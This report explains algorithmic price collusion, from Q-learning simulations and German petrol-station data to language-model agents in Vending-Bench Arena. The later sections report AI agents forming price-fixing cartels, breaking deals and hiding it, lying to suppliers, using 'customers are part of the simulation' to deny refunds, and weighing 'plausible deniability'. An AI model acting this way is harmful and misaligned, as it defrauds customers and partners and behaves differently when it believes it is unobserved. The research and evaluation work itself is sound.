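### How likely high prices are in practice

Cooper and colleagues showed that high prices can persist when sellers know neither number, but not that they will arise. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) addresses this gap by starting from more natural conditions. Sellers charge independent random prices for a while, then repeatedly refit a line and charge the price that is best according to it. Prices end up above the competitive level whenever the sellers' early prices were similar enough and either all above or all below that level.

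Suppose both drinks shops experiment around $4.50. Both find they should charge more, so they raise their prices over the same weeks. Their records now show the two prices rising together, which makes customers look less sensitive to price, so both shops raise prices again. With small enough experiments and enough time, they reach $6. If they had experimented around $5.50, they would have stayed there, so starting too low leads to higher prices. Larger independent experiments weaken the effect by adding price changes that the rival didn't share.

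Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 Boston rentals, each priced by a separate seller. When rents started 20% below the competitive level, most had risen above that level within five rounds of refitting, so this mechanism needn't take decades. The simulation assumes that actual rents are competitive, so it can't show whether landlords were already charging more than the competitive level.

Wu and Zeevi are less worried, because they expect sellers to keep experimenting. In their model, a seller that varies its price much more than its rivals learns its true slope, while the others generally don't. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than the rest, and if all of them keep doing so independently, prices become competitive. Wu and Zeevi regard high prices in these markets as failures to learn rather than as collusion. But *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*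 (2026) shows that sellers whose experiments are positively correlated can settle above the competitive price even if they never stop experimenting. Two shops' experiments would be correlated in this way if, for example, both tested higher prices in the first week of every month.

There is little evidence from real markets. Hansen and colleagues compared the prices of the top two sellers for each of 830 best-selling Amazon products, using data collected in 2014 and 2015. They estimated how steady demand was from the flow of new reviews. Where demand was steadiest, the two sellers' prices tended to be more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits their theory, but they couldn't observe the sellers' algorithms or costs, and a shared supplier could also make two prices move together.

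A seller can avoid the problem by including rivals' prices in its demand model, as long as those prices don't always move with its own. Wu and Zeevi found that sellers that did this reached the competitive price and could gradually stop experimenting, whereas sellers that ignored rivals reached it only if they kept experimenting for ever. Doing so would cost a drinks shop $7.50 a week if it varied its price by 50 cents either way. Using rivals' prices to estimate demand is different from using software to respond to them, which can keep prices high in other ways.

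## What happens when sellers' learning algorithms price against each other

Sellers can end up with high prices by accident when their demand models leave out each other. Software that tracks a rival's price can also keep prices high by making undercutting unprofitable.

Suppose the two drinks shops, each with sales of Q = 200 − 30p + 10r, both charge the monopoly price of $6. If one cuts its price to $5.20, its weekly profit rises from $320 to $333, a gain of about $13. If the other shop then matches the cut, each earns $307 a week until prices recover, about $13 less than before. An owner who values a dollar next week at 95 cents would still be 64 cents ahead after one week of matched prices, but $11 behind after two. A shop that expects at least two such weeks therefore has no reason to cut its price. Economists call this tacit collusion: holding prices above the competitive level without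 any agreement or message between the sellers. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, so regulators would find it hard to act against algorithms that learned to collude this way on their own.

### How Q-learning sets a price

Most studies of this question use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each possible situation, or state, and a column for each price it could charge. The state is usually the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the total current and future profit from charging price p in state s and then charging whichever prices look best in later periods.

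After each period, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s′ is the next state, max Q(s′, p′) is the highest entry in that state's row, and δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α sets how much weight the new result gets.

Say both drinks shops charged $6 last week, and one shop's table values a cut to $5.20 at $6,300. The shop tries the cut and earns $333. The next state is one in which it charged $5.20 and its rival charged $6, and the best entry in that row is $6,100. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new value of the cut is

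0.85 × 6,300 + 0.15 × (333 + 0.95 × 6,100) ≈ $6,274

The price cut raised this week's profit, but its value in the table fell because the estimated profit from the next state was lower. The algorithm could learn to avoid price wars through updates like this, without anyone programming in the concept of a price war.

With probability ε, the algorithm explores by picking a price at random. Otherwise, it charges the price with the highest entry in the current row. Many studies start with ε = 1 and let it shrink as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods elapsed. If β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, the chance of a random price is about 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

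### High prices and price wars in simulation

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning algorithms compete in a simulated market with logit demand. Before random tastes, each product's utility was (2 − p)/0.25, where 2 is its quality and p is its price. Each unit cost 1 to produce. The competitive price was therefore about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The algorithms could choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each algorithm's Q-table therefore had 15 × 15 = 225 rows, one for each pair of prices, and 3,375 entries.

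The researchers measured the outcome with what is now usually called a collusion index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The score is 0 when profits equal those at the competitive price and 1 when they equal those at the monopoly price. For the drinks shops, those profits are $307 and $320 a week, so an average profit of about $314 would score 0.5.

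The index averaged between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. It fell to 0.16 when the algorithms gave little weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), and it was also low when they had no memory of past prices. Both results fit the theory of tacit collusion, since a threat of future price cuts can't deter a seller that ignores future profits, and a seller with no memory can't carry out the threat.

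Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by waiting until the algorithms had settled, then forcing one to undercut for a single period. The other algorithm cut its price in the next period, and prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. When both had settled at 1.78, for example, the other algorithm dropped to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95% of cases, the undercutting algorithm earned less overall than if it had kept its price.

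After a small forced cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as a punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

The weakness of the result is that the algorithms learned slowly. With middling learning and exploration rates, they needed 850,000 periods on average before their policies stopped changing, which is about 24 years at one price change every 15 minutes. Profits began to rise well before then, but the researchers still call the timescale an open issue.

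### Punishment or failed learning

High prices after a long training run can have two explanations. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a distinction between genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain the prices, and spurious collusion, in which the algorithms have merely failed to find a profitable undercut. If the collusion is spurious, one seller could profit by installing better software, and prices would probably fall.

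In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market, then switched off learning and exploration to examine the finished policies. The collusion index, which they calculated from prices rather than profits, averaged 0.67. Using prices tends to give a lower number. For example, if the drinks shops' prices were 67% of the way from $5.20 to $6, the shops would earn 89% of the extra profit from monopoly pricing.

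A repeat of the earlier experiment gave the same result. The rival cut its price after a forced cut in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. But when one algorithm was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other also cut its own in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and then both returned to their old prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that Epivent and Lambin had already found this pattern. A cartel would have little reason to punish a price rise, since a seller benefits when its rival charges more. The pattern doesn't rule out punishment, though, because an algorithm that cuts its price after any unexpected change could still discourage undercutting.

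The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it looks. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible states eventually led to the same prices or the same repeating cycle. Prices would therefore have recovered after any disturbance, not just a price cut.

In the most damaging test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible response to each frozen algorithm. A single price cut followed by a return to the old policy usually lost money, but the best complete plan raised an algorithm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had reported that, in their main setting, the algorithms were typically within about 0.2% of the best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the figures differ because the original check covered only changes to one price, after which the algorithm returned to its learned policy. A plan that keeps adjusting to the rival's reactions can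 do much better. They also trained five pairs of algorithms with the original stopping rule, and the available gain was still 10.4%.

So the algorithms had learned to avoid one simple kind of undercutting, but better kinds would still have been profitable. Finding those required knowing the rival's complete table and facing a rival that never updated it. A real seller would have neither advantage, so high prices could last for some time before its software found a profitable way to undercut.

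Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each trained algorithm with a fixed rule that charged a high price until its opponent undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. An algorithm that had learned to account for punishment would not undercut this rule, but 77% of the trained algorithms did so within four periods and permanently lost the high prices. The researchers wrote two working punishment rules by hand, showing that a table with 3,375 entries is large enough to hold one, but training hadn't produced any.

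### Exploration and the choice of algorithm

An algorithm learns most about untried prices while its rival is pricing at random. A random rival doesn't retaliate, so the best response to it can't be a collusive strategy, as *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out. The algorithms have to learn collusion later, as they explore less and have fewer chances to test alternatives. *Learning to Charge More* proves that high prices can then become permanent, and gives a minimum probability that this will happen.

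Several studies have changed how the algorithms learn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted algorithms also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged, using the profit each price would have earned. A real seller would need a demand model to do that. A good pricing simulator might therefore make a market more competitive, because it would show each seller that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that the algorithms without such updates in that study had explored mechanically, and that such algorithms do learn genuine collusion when they explore randomly.

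The timing of price changes also affects collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) tested algorithms with no memory of past prices and a constant exploration rate. The algorithms hardly colluded when the two sellers rarely updated their prices at the same time. Raising the exploration rate also lowered the collusion index at first, but high rates raised it again, simply because random prices tend to be higher than competitive ones.

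Sellers might avoid exploration if it lowers prices. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) studies two sellers that each choose how much their algorithm explores, then let it set prices. In every equilibrium of this model, both earn more than they would at competitive prices. In simulations, they tended to explore more than was good for their joint profit, so competition over exploration reduced collusion but did not eliminate it.

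The number of available prices also affects the results. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept training at 2 million periods and increased the number of prices from 15 to 100, their price-based index fell from 0.64 to 0.24. Calvano and colleagues still found an index of 0.70 with 100 prices, but they measured profits and trained until the policies were stable. The different measure explains only part of the gap, because with demand like the drinks shops', a price index of 0.24 would correspond to a profit index of about 0.42, still below 0.70.

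Q-learning may also be a poor stand-in for the software that sellers use. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, argue that it learns too slowly for real pricing and that there is no evidence it is widely used. They tested four faster algorithms that learn only from their own profits, over 250,000 periods and with three kinds of demand. Prices stayed well above the competitive level only when both sellers used UCB, the algorithm in Hansen, Misra and Pai's simulations. When they used different algorithms, prices ended up at or close to the competitive level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a Q-learning algorithm paired with a language-model seller also didn't sustain collusion.

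But better algorithms won't necessarily make markets more competitive. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tested a more advanced class of algorithms than Q-learning, and in some runs they learned collusive prices much faster than in the original study. In those runs, each algorithm was also playing a best response to the other, so neither could have earned more by undercutting.

### Meeting an unfamiliar rival

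A retailer would not let an algorithm experiment on customers for 24 years, so it would train the algorithm in a simulator against a simulated competitor, then deploy it against a rival whose algorithm had trained elsewhere.

Calvano and colleagues split up their trained pairs and matched each algorithm with one it had not trained with. The collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The index rose again as the algorithms kept learning without further exploration. They settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit than before.

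In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn ran a more thorough test of changing an algorithm's opponent. They used almost the same market, with 20 possible prices and eight levels of unit cost from 1 to 1.7. They raised product quality in step with cost, so the competitive and monopoly profits were the same at every cost level. In training, the collusion index averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost level. Training consistently took more than a million rounds and averaged over two million.

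They then froze the policies and paired algorithms from separate training runs that differed only in their random numbers. Average play was close to competitive and stayed so however long the algorithms played. When the new rival also had a different unit cost from the old one, the index was 72% lower on average than in training. It fell most when the cost difference was small, and less when the difference was larger because the seller with the lower cost did well.

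Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random pairings of their own frozen algorithms, and their price-based index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Even algorithms from pairs that had settled on the same price did no better when matched with each other.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to overfitting, as each algorithm had learned the habits of one partner. For example, two pairs of drinks shops might both settle at $6 but learn different responses to a disturbance. The first pair charges $5.20, then $5.60, then $6, while the second drops to $4.80 and goes straight back to $6. If one shop from each pair then competes with the other, they will soon reach combinations of prices that were rare in both shops' training. The table entries for those combinations are little better than guesses, and they may lead both shops to settle at a low price.

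If the algorithms kept updating their tables, they could restore much of the collusion, but this again took a long time. A seller that trains its algorithm in a simulator therefore can't treat the simulated profit as a forecast. If that profit depends on cooperation with the simulated competitor, most of it may disappear on the first day in the real market, even with a perfect demand model.

The researchers then removed the rival's price from the state, leaving each algorithm with only its own previous price. The collusion index was now almost the same with a stranger as with the training partner. This makes sense because, once such an algorithm stops learning, its next price depends only on its last one, so replacing the rival can't change what it charges. However, the index was high only in the settings with higher costs, and letting the algorithms continue learning made it worse.

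An algorithm that can't see its rival's price can't respond when the rival undercuts it, so a rival that kept learning could take its customers without starting a price war. An algorithm that is robust to a new partner may therefore still be vulnerable to a competitor that tries to exploit it. Eschenbaum and colleagues see a different danger, that firms could agree on how to design their algorithms, for example what information to leave out, and then train them separately.

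### Choosing which trained policy to deploy

Eschenbaum and colleagues paired policies from matching training runs without asking whether a seller would want to use them. A real seller could test many policies, choose one, and decide how quickly it should adapt. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) treat these choices as a game.

They first ran 500 training sessions, which produced 1,000 Q-learning policies, and chose three types:

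- "Less colluding" policies had earned relatively little with their training partner.
- "Colluding" policies had earned a lot with their partner but did badly against an opponent that played the best response to them.
- "Robust colluding" policies did well in both cases.

Each seller either picks a type and a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005, or starts with a random table. The researchers simulated every combination for 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes, and then looked for Nash equilibria in these choices.

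When both sellers had unit costs of 1, there was an equilibrium in which both deployed a colluding policy and let it adapt quickly, with a collusion index of about 0.70. In another equilibrium, the sellers chose at random between colluding and robust colluding policies, and the index was about 0.50. Sellers acting purely in their own interest could therefore end up with high prices within months, even though their algorithms had not interacted before deployment.

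This seems to contradict Eschenbaum and colleagues, but their lowest figures are for frozen policies, which no longer learn. At a learning rate of 0.5, an algorithm replaces half of an old entry after one period, so it can adapt to an unfamiliar opponent far faster than at the usual training rate of 0.15. Slower adaptation suits the robust policies, which already do reasonably well against a range of opponents.

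Collusion was weaker under several other conditions. When both sellers' costs fell to 0.8, the incentive to undercut grew and the index dropped. When the sellers had only 3,000 rounds, about a month, their algorithms had less time to adapt and tended towards robust policies, which reduced collusion. Collusion also weakened when the algorithms started with pessimistic estimates of future profit, consistent with facing an uncooperative rival.

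Unequal costs had the largest effect. When one seller's cost was 1 and the other's 0.8, the cheaper seller did best with a less collusive policy that hardly adapted, and high prices no longer lasted. Calvano and colleagues found an index of 0.76 when one seller's cost was half the other's, but they gave both sellers the same learning settings. Luo and colleagues' result is more relevant to real markets, where a low-cost seller can choose its own settings.

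The study's setup still favoured collusion in some ways. Each seller knew the other's cost, and both chose from the same family of algorithms. Each policy also trained with the costs and demand it would face when deployed, so its simulator was perfect except for the identity of the rival. A real seller's simulator would get the demand curve somewhat wrong, and Luo and colleagues didn't test how much that would matter.

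The researchers did find that the choice of algorithm can make collusion easy to exploit. UCB policies colluded more with each other than Q-learning policies did. But when they added a Q-learning algorithm with a random starting table to the UCB options, it became part of the equilibrium because it was a best response to most of the UCB policies.

### German petrol stations

Simulations can't show what sellers' actual software does. The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined petrol stations in Germany, where algorithmic pricing software became widely available in 2017.

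Because the researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, they looked for sudden, lasting changes in each station's pricing that would suggest it had switched to an algorithm. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

A simple comparison of stations with and without the software could be misleading, because a station might adopt it when its local market was already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's head office as an instrument for adoption by its stations. The head office's decision makes each station more likely to adopt the software but is less likely to depend on conditions in one town. The instrument would fail if head offices changed something else that affected margins at the same time, such as their general pricing policy.

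Adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In the working-paper version, Assad and her co-authors put the increase at 9%. They also looked separately at markets with two stations:

| Stations using the software | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | 28% higher |

The published version finds the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

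The results suggest that the software reduced competition between stations that both used it. If it had only helped stations judge demand better, a station with no competitors should have benefited too. The margin is only part of the price, so the price drivers paid would have risen by less than 28%. If the drinks shops' margin rose by 28% from $3.20, the price of a drink would rise by about 17%.

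*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that the higher margins took a couple of years to appear, about as long as people have taken to establish tacit collusion in petrol markets. That is far quicker than Q-learning in the original simulation. The delay could reflect algorithms gradually learning not to undercut, or managers gradually learning how a rival's software responds and changing their own settings. A separate possibility is that stations may have bought software from the same supplier. Without access to the software, researchers can't distinguish between these explanations.

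### Online retail

Bichler and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms were involved in pricing about a third of roughly 1,600 best-selling Amazon products in 2015. By 2021, more than 130 companies were selling a total of 185 pricing algorithms, so two competitors may well use different ones. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, using different algorithms usually led to competitive prices.

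Newer studies nevertheless suggest that automated pricing can raise prices online. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Musolff that found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. These patterns are suggestive, but critics of the Q-learning experiments have shown that a sequence of price cuts and recoveries can easily be mistaken for punishment.

Lee also cites research by Brown and MacKay showing that prices rise for all sellers when some can change theirs faster than others. This could happen with the drinks shops even without any learning. Suppose the owner sets her price once a week, and her rival's software immediately responds with its most profitable price, which is $4.33 plus a sixth of hers. She knows that if she charges more, the rival will too, so her best price is $5.29 and the rival's is $5.22. Both would charge $5.20 if neither could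 react. Compared with that case, the owner earns about 25 cents more a week and the rival earns $3 more.

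## How language-model agents price, bargain and collude in simulated markets

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning algorithms took about 850,000 periods to settle at high prices. Language-model agents can reach them within a few hundred, probably because their training data already includes explanations of what a price war is and why sellers try to avoid one.

### Agents that only post prices

Later studies build on the experiment that Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They put language-model agents into the same kind of logit market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each period, an agent reads an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a long record of its own and its rival's past prices, and notes it wrote to itself earlier. It then replies with one price. The agents can't send each other messages.

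Prices settled above the competitive level, and came close to the monopoly price when Bichler and colleagues repeated the experiment. The wording of the prompt affected prices; for example, agents charged less when reminded that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that prices stayed above the competitive level under every wording tested, and also when the products differed in quality or demand was random. A company could therefore raise its prices by adding a phrase to its prompt, even if nobody would think of the phrase as an instruction to collude.

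### A market where undercutting pays more

Bichler and colleagues also tested a market in which the products are identical and every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Suppose two kiosks each buy drinks for $2 and share a pool of customers, who buy 200 − 20p drinks a week, where p is the lower of the two prices. If both charge $6, each sells 40 drinks and makes a profit of $160. If one cuts its price to $5.90, it sells 82 drinks and makes about $320, while the other makes nothing. Each kiosk gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $2.

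The researchers tested two ways of using a language model in this market. The single-price agent works like the one in Fish and colleagues' experiment. The distribution agent assigns a probability to each of 21 possible prices, and software draws prices from that distribution for the next 25 or 50 periods. This agent receives a summary of its own results instead of the full price history, and it doesn't receive its rival's prices. It is much cheaper to run because it calls the language model less often.

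Two single-price agents kept prices high even here, and left consumers with only 15% of the total gains from trade. Two distribution agents soon cut prices to near cost, which left consumers with 95%.

To find out which difference mattered, the researchers returned to the logit market and changed one feature of the single-price agent at a time. Asking for probabilities instead of one price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the price-based collusion index. Combining all the distribution agent's features, with 50 periods between updates, gave an index of 0.13. Results varied widely between the five runs of each version, so the halving is only a rough estimate.

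The agents' notes fit this explanation. Agents discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes when they could see the full history and the rival's prices, compared with 3% to 6% when they saw only summaries of their own results. They wrote, for example, about how to avoid a price war. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the agents' prices also changed with the information they were shown.

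Sellers have a reason to adopt either kind of agent. Against each of four standard learning algorithms, the distribution agent took 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting the algorithm while it was still learning. The single-price agent took 63% in one run against one of these algorithms. It did badly against a faster algorithm that used the agent's prices to calculate what each price it hadn't charged would have earned. That algorithm priced slightly below the agent's high price and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the agent stopped keeping its price high, and both sellers' prices fell.

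### High prices as an umbrella

Bichler and colleagues paired a single-price agent with an agent that gave a new distribution of prices every period. They found a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest, in which one seller keeps its price high and the other makes money by pricing just below it.

In one run, both agents could see each other's prices. After about 45 periods of low prices, both moved to the top of the range. Over the last 100 periods, the single-price agent always charged the maximum. The other agent matched it two-thirds of the time. The rest of the time, it charged one step less and took every customer. It earned 66% of the profit.

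The split between the kiosks is almost the same. If one always charges $6 and the other charges $6 for two weeks and $5.90 in the third, they earn $320 and $640 over the three weeks. The first kiosk could retaliate, but a price war would leave both with almost nothing, so it may do better to put up with losing every third week.

In another run, the distribution agent couldn't see its rival's price. It learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable and followed its rival up. The single-price agent sometimes undercut it to win customers back, then raised its price again. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, compared with a maximum of 0.36 and a competitive range that ended at about 0.126. Hiding rivals' prices had lowered prices between identical agents, but it didn't make this market competitive.

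These mixed markets had one run each, and the results for larger groups show that a single run can mislead. Three single-price agents ended with an average market price of 0.26, while four settled at the maximum and split the profit equally. A fourth competitor is unlikely to raise prices reliably. The four agents probably happened to settle on a high price, while the three kept undercutting one another.

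### Agents that differ from one another

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* studies sellers that differ in patience, information or software. It starts with a textbook model in which each seller charges a high price until one of them undercuts it, then charges the competitive price from then on.

Its demand formula has the same form as that of the two drinks shops, where a cut from $6 to $5.20 gains about $13 in the first week and loses the same amount in each week of matched prices. If the matching never ends, the cut is unprofitable when

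δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1

which means that the owner values a dollar next week at 50 cents or more. Almost any owner does, but one who cares only about this week's profit will undercut, and the arrangement then collapses for both.

Poor information has a similar effect. If the rival has only a probability ρ of noticing the cut each week, δ must be at least 1 / (1 + ρ), which is 0.8 when ρ is 25%. A rival that couldn't see prices would have to notice its own sales falling from 80 drinks to 72, when they already vary by about 15 a week.

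The researchers then tested agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits but not the demand formula, and the prompt specified how far ahead they should plan.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices | 7% |
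| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as the model predicted. A difference in capability had little effect, because the larger model (32 billion parameters) set a high price and the smaller one (14 billion) followed. The 36% for three sellers is surprising, although prices took longer to settle than with two. The competitive price is usually lower with more sellers, so the same price is a larger percentage above it, which may partly explain the result.

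Real companies differ in most of these ways, so tests that pair identical agents probably exaggerate the risk. But the result for unequal models suggests that not every difference reduces it. The researchers repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini and found the same main patterns.

### Agents that can send messages

Giving an agent an email account lets it propose a cartel directly, when it would otherwise have to signal its intentions through the prices it posts.

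The best-known test of how agents price, bargain and collude grew out of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business from the first section. When Backlund and Petersson introduced Vending-Bench in February 2025, the main problem was incompetence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or had a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

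Their company, Andon Labs, later released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with refund requests, and it is told in the prompt that only its final bank balance counts. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored on its own balance.

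The prompt can add more pressure. One prompt used to test Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to notes published under the title *Andon Labs*. A cartel formed under that threat is weaker evidence of what an agent would do with ordinary business instructions.

Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in February 2026. Claude World, summarising Andon Labs' findings, reports that it recruited all three of its competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The models released after it differ a lot:

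| Model | Date of report | Behaviour towards rivals in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Joined cartels, but less than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | The only model to start price collusion in five games |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part |

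The first row comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, while GPT-5.5 never did.

According to the same post, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Those runs were in other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, not in the Arena. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to form cartels. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to propose a deal, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

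### Cartels that don't last

Agents can agree on a price and then break the agreement. In a July 2026 contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 once the others had agreed (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026). Each bottle cost the sellers $1.50.

The cut reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64, so it needed to sell only 1.6% more drinks to raise its profit. A one-cent cut is enough to win those sales if simulated customers always choose the cheapest machine, but real people on a busy street might not notice it. How much an agent gains from breaking a cartel therefore depends on the simulator's demand model.

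Opus 5 was the least reliable partner. It broke 11 agreements across all the games, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. According to TechFeed, it abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't mention this for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3. It also started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered other sellers bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but still later proposed setting price floors or dividing the products between the sellers.

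Some news reports give the wrong result for this contest. For example, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) states that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but that is its average on Vending-Bench 2, where it had no competitors. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead of Opus 5 in the Arena, with about $7,400 to $7,000, and that Kimi K3 had about $3,200.

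Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports both kinds of score for three later models:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All five models made less money with rivals nearby. Opus 5, which joined a cartel in every game, finished with a balance more than a third lower than when it ran alone, while Opus 5.5, which never joined one, finished about an eighth lower. This shows that frequent price-fixing in the Arena needn't mean high profits. It doesn't show that cartels are unprofitable, because the two models faced different opponents and Opus 5 kept breaking its own agreements. To judge the harm to customers, a researcher would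 need to know what the machines charged and for how long.

The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is encouraging, but the evidence for it comes from four games in which the other two models didn't collude either. GPT-6 Sol won three of them.

### Lying to suppliers

The three models that avoided cartels all lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed it had made up the number.

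In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had just refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. In another run, it multiplied its real costs by about 0.79 and presented the results as what a previous distributor had charged. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, also kept goods it hadn't been charged for. GPT-6 Astra was more profitable than Sol, making $15,515 alone, and never lied, so a model can do well on this test without lying.

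A lie that cuts the cost of a soda by 26% may also be a kind of simulator exploitation. A real wholesaler knows roughly what its competitors charge, can ask to see an invoice, and may stop dealing with a customer who invents quotes. If the simulated supplier does none of this, an agent trained in the simulator would learn that lying is far more profitable than it really is. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it was also buying elsewhere.

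### Agents that know the market is simulated

Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model worked out during the "vending machine test" that it was in a simulation. Fable 5 used this as a reason not to pay a refund, writing that "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

Like people playing video games, such agents may behave worse when they identify a market as simulated, because nobody will be hurt. If so, the Arena overstates how often they would form cartels in real shops. Alternatively, they may be using the simulation as an excuse for what they would have done anyway.

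Fable 5's reasoning gives some support to the second view. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It would have had little need for deniability if it had ruled out real consequences. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, although it could equally have excused the fraud as part of a simulation. Andon Labs suggests that the model's limits may depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour rather than on how harmful it is, but calls this speculative.

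According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has shown that AI models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people can tell a game from real life. A model that mistakes a real shop for a test could do real harm, while one that suspects someone is testing its honesty might behave better than usual.

Different tests of the same model can give very different impressions. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Andon Labs published the Arena results within a week. Both sets of results can be correct, because Anthropic's figure came from its standard audits, while in the Arena the model competed for a year with a single financial target. A seller that wants to know how an agent will price should give more weight to a test that resembles its own market.

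Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same agent in the same market many times and varying only the evidence that the market is real. If cartels formed less often as that evidence grew stronger, the agent's awareness of the simulation would be part of the cause of the collusion.

### What happens in real shops

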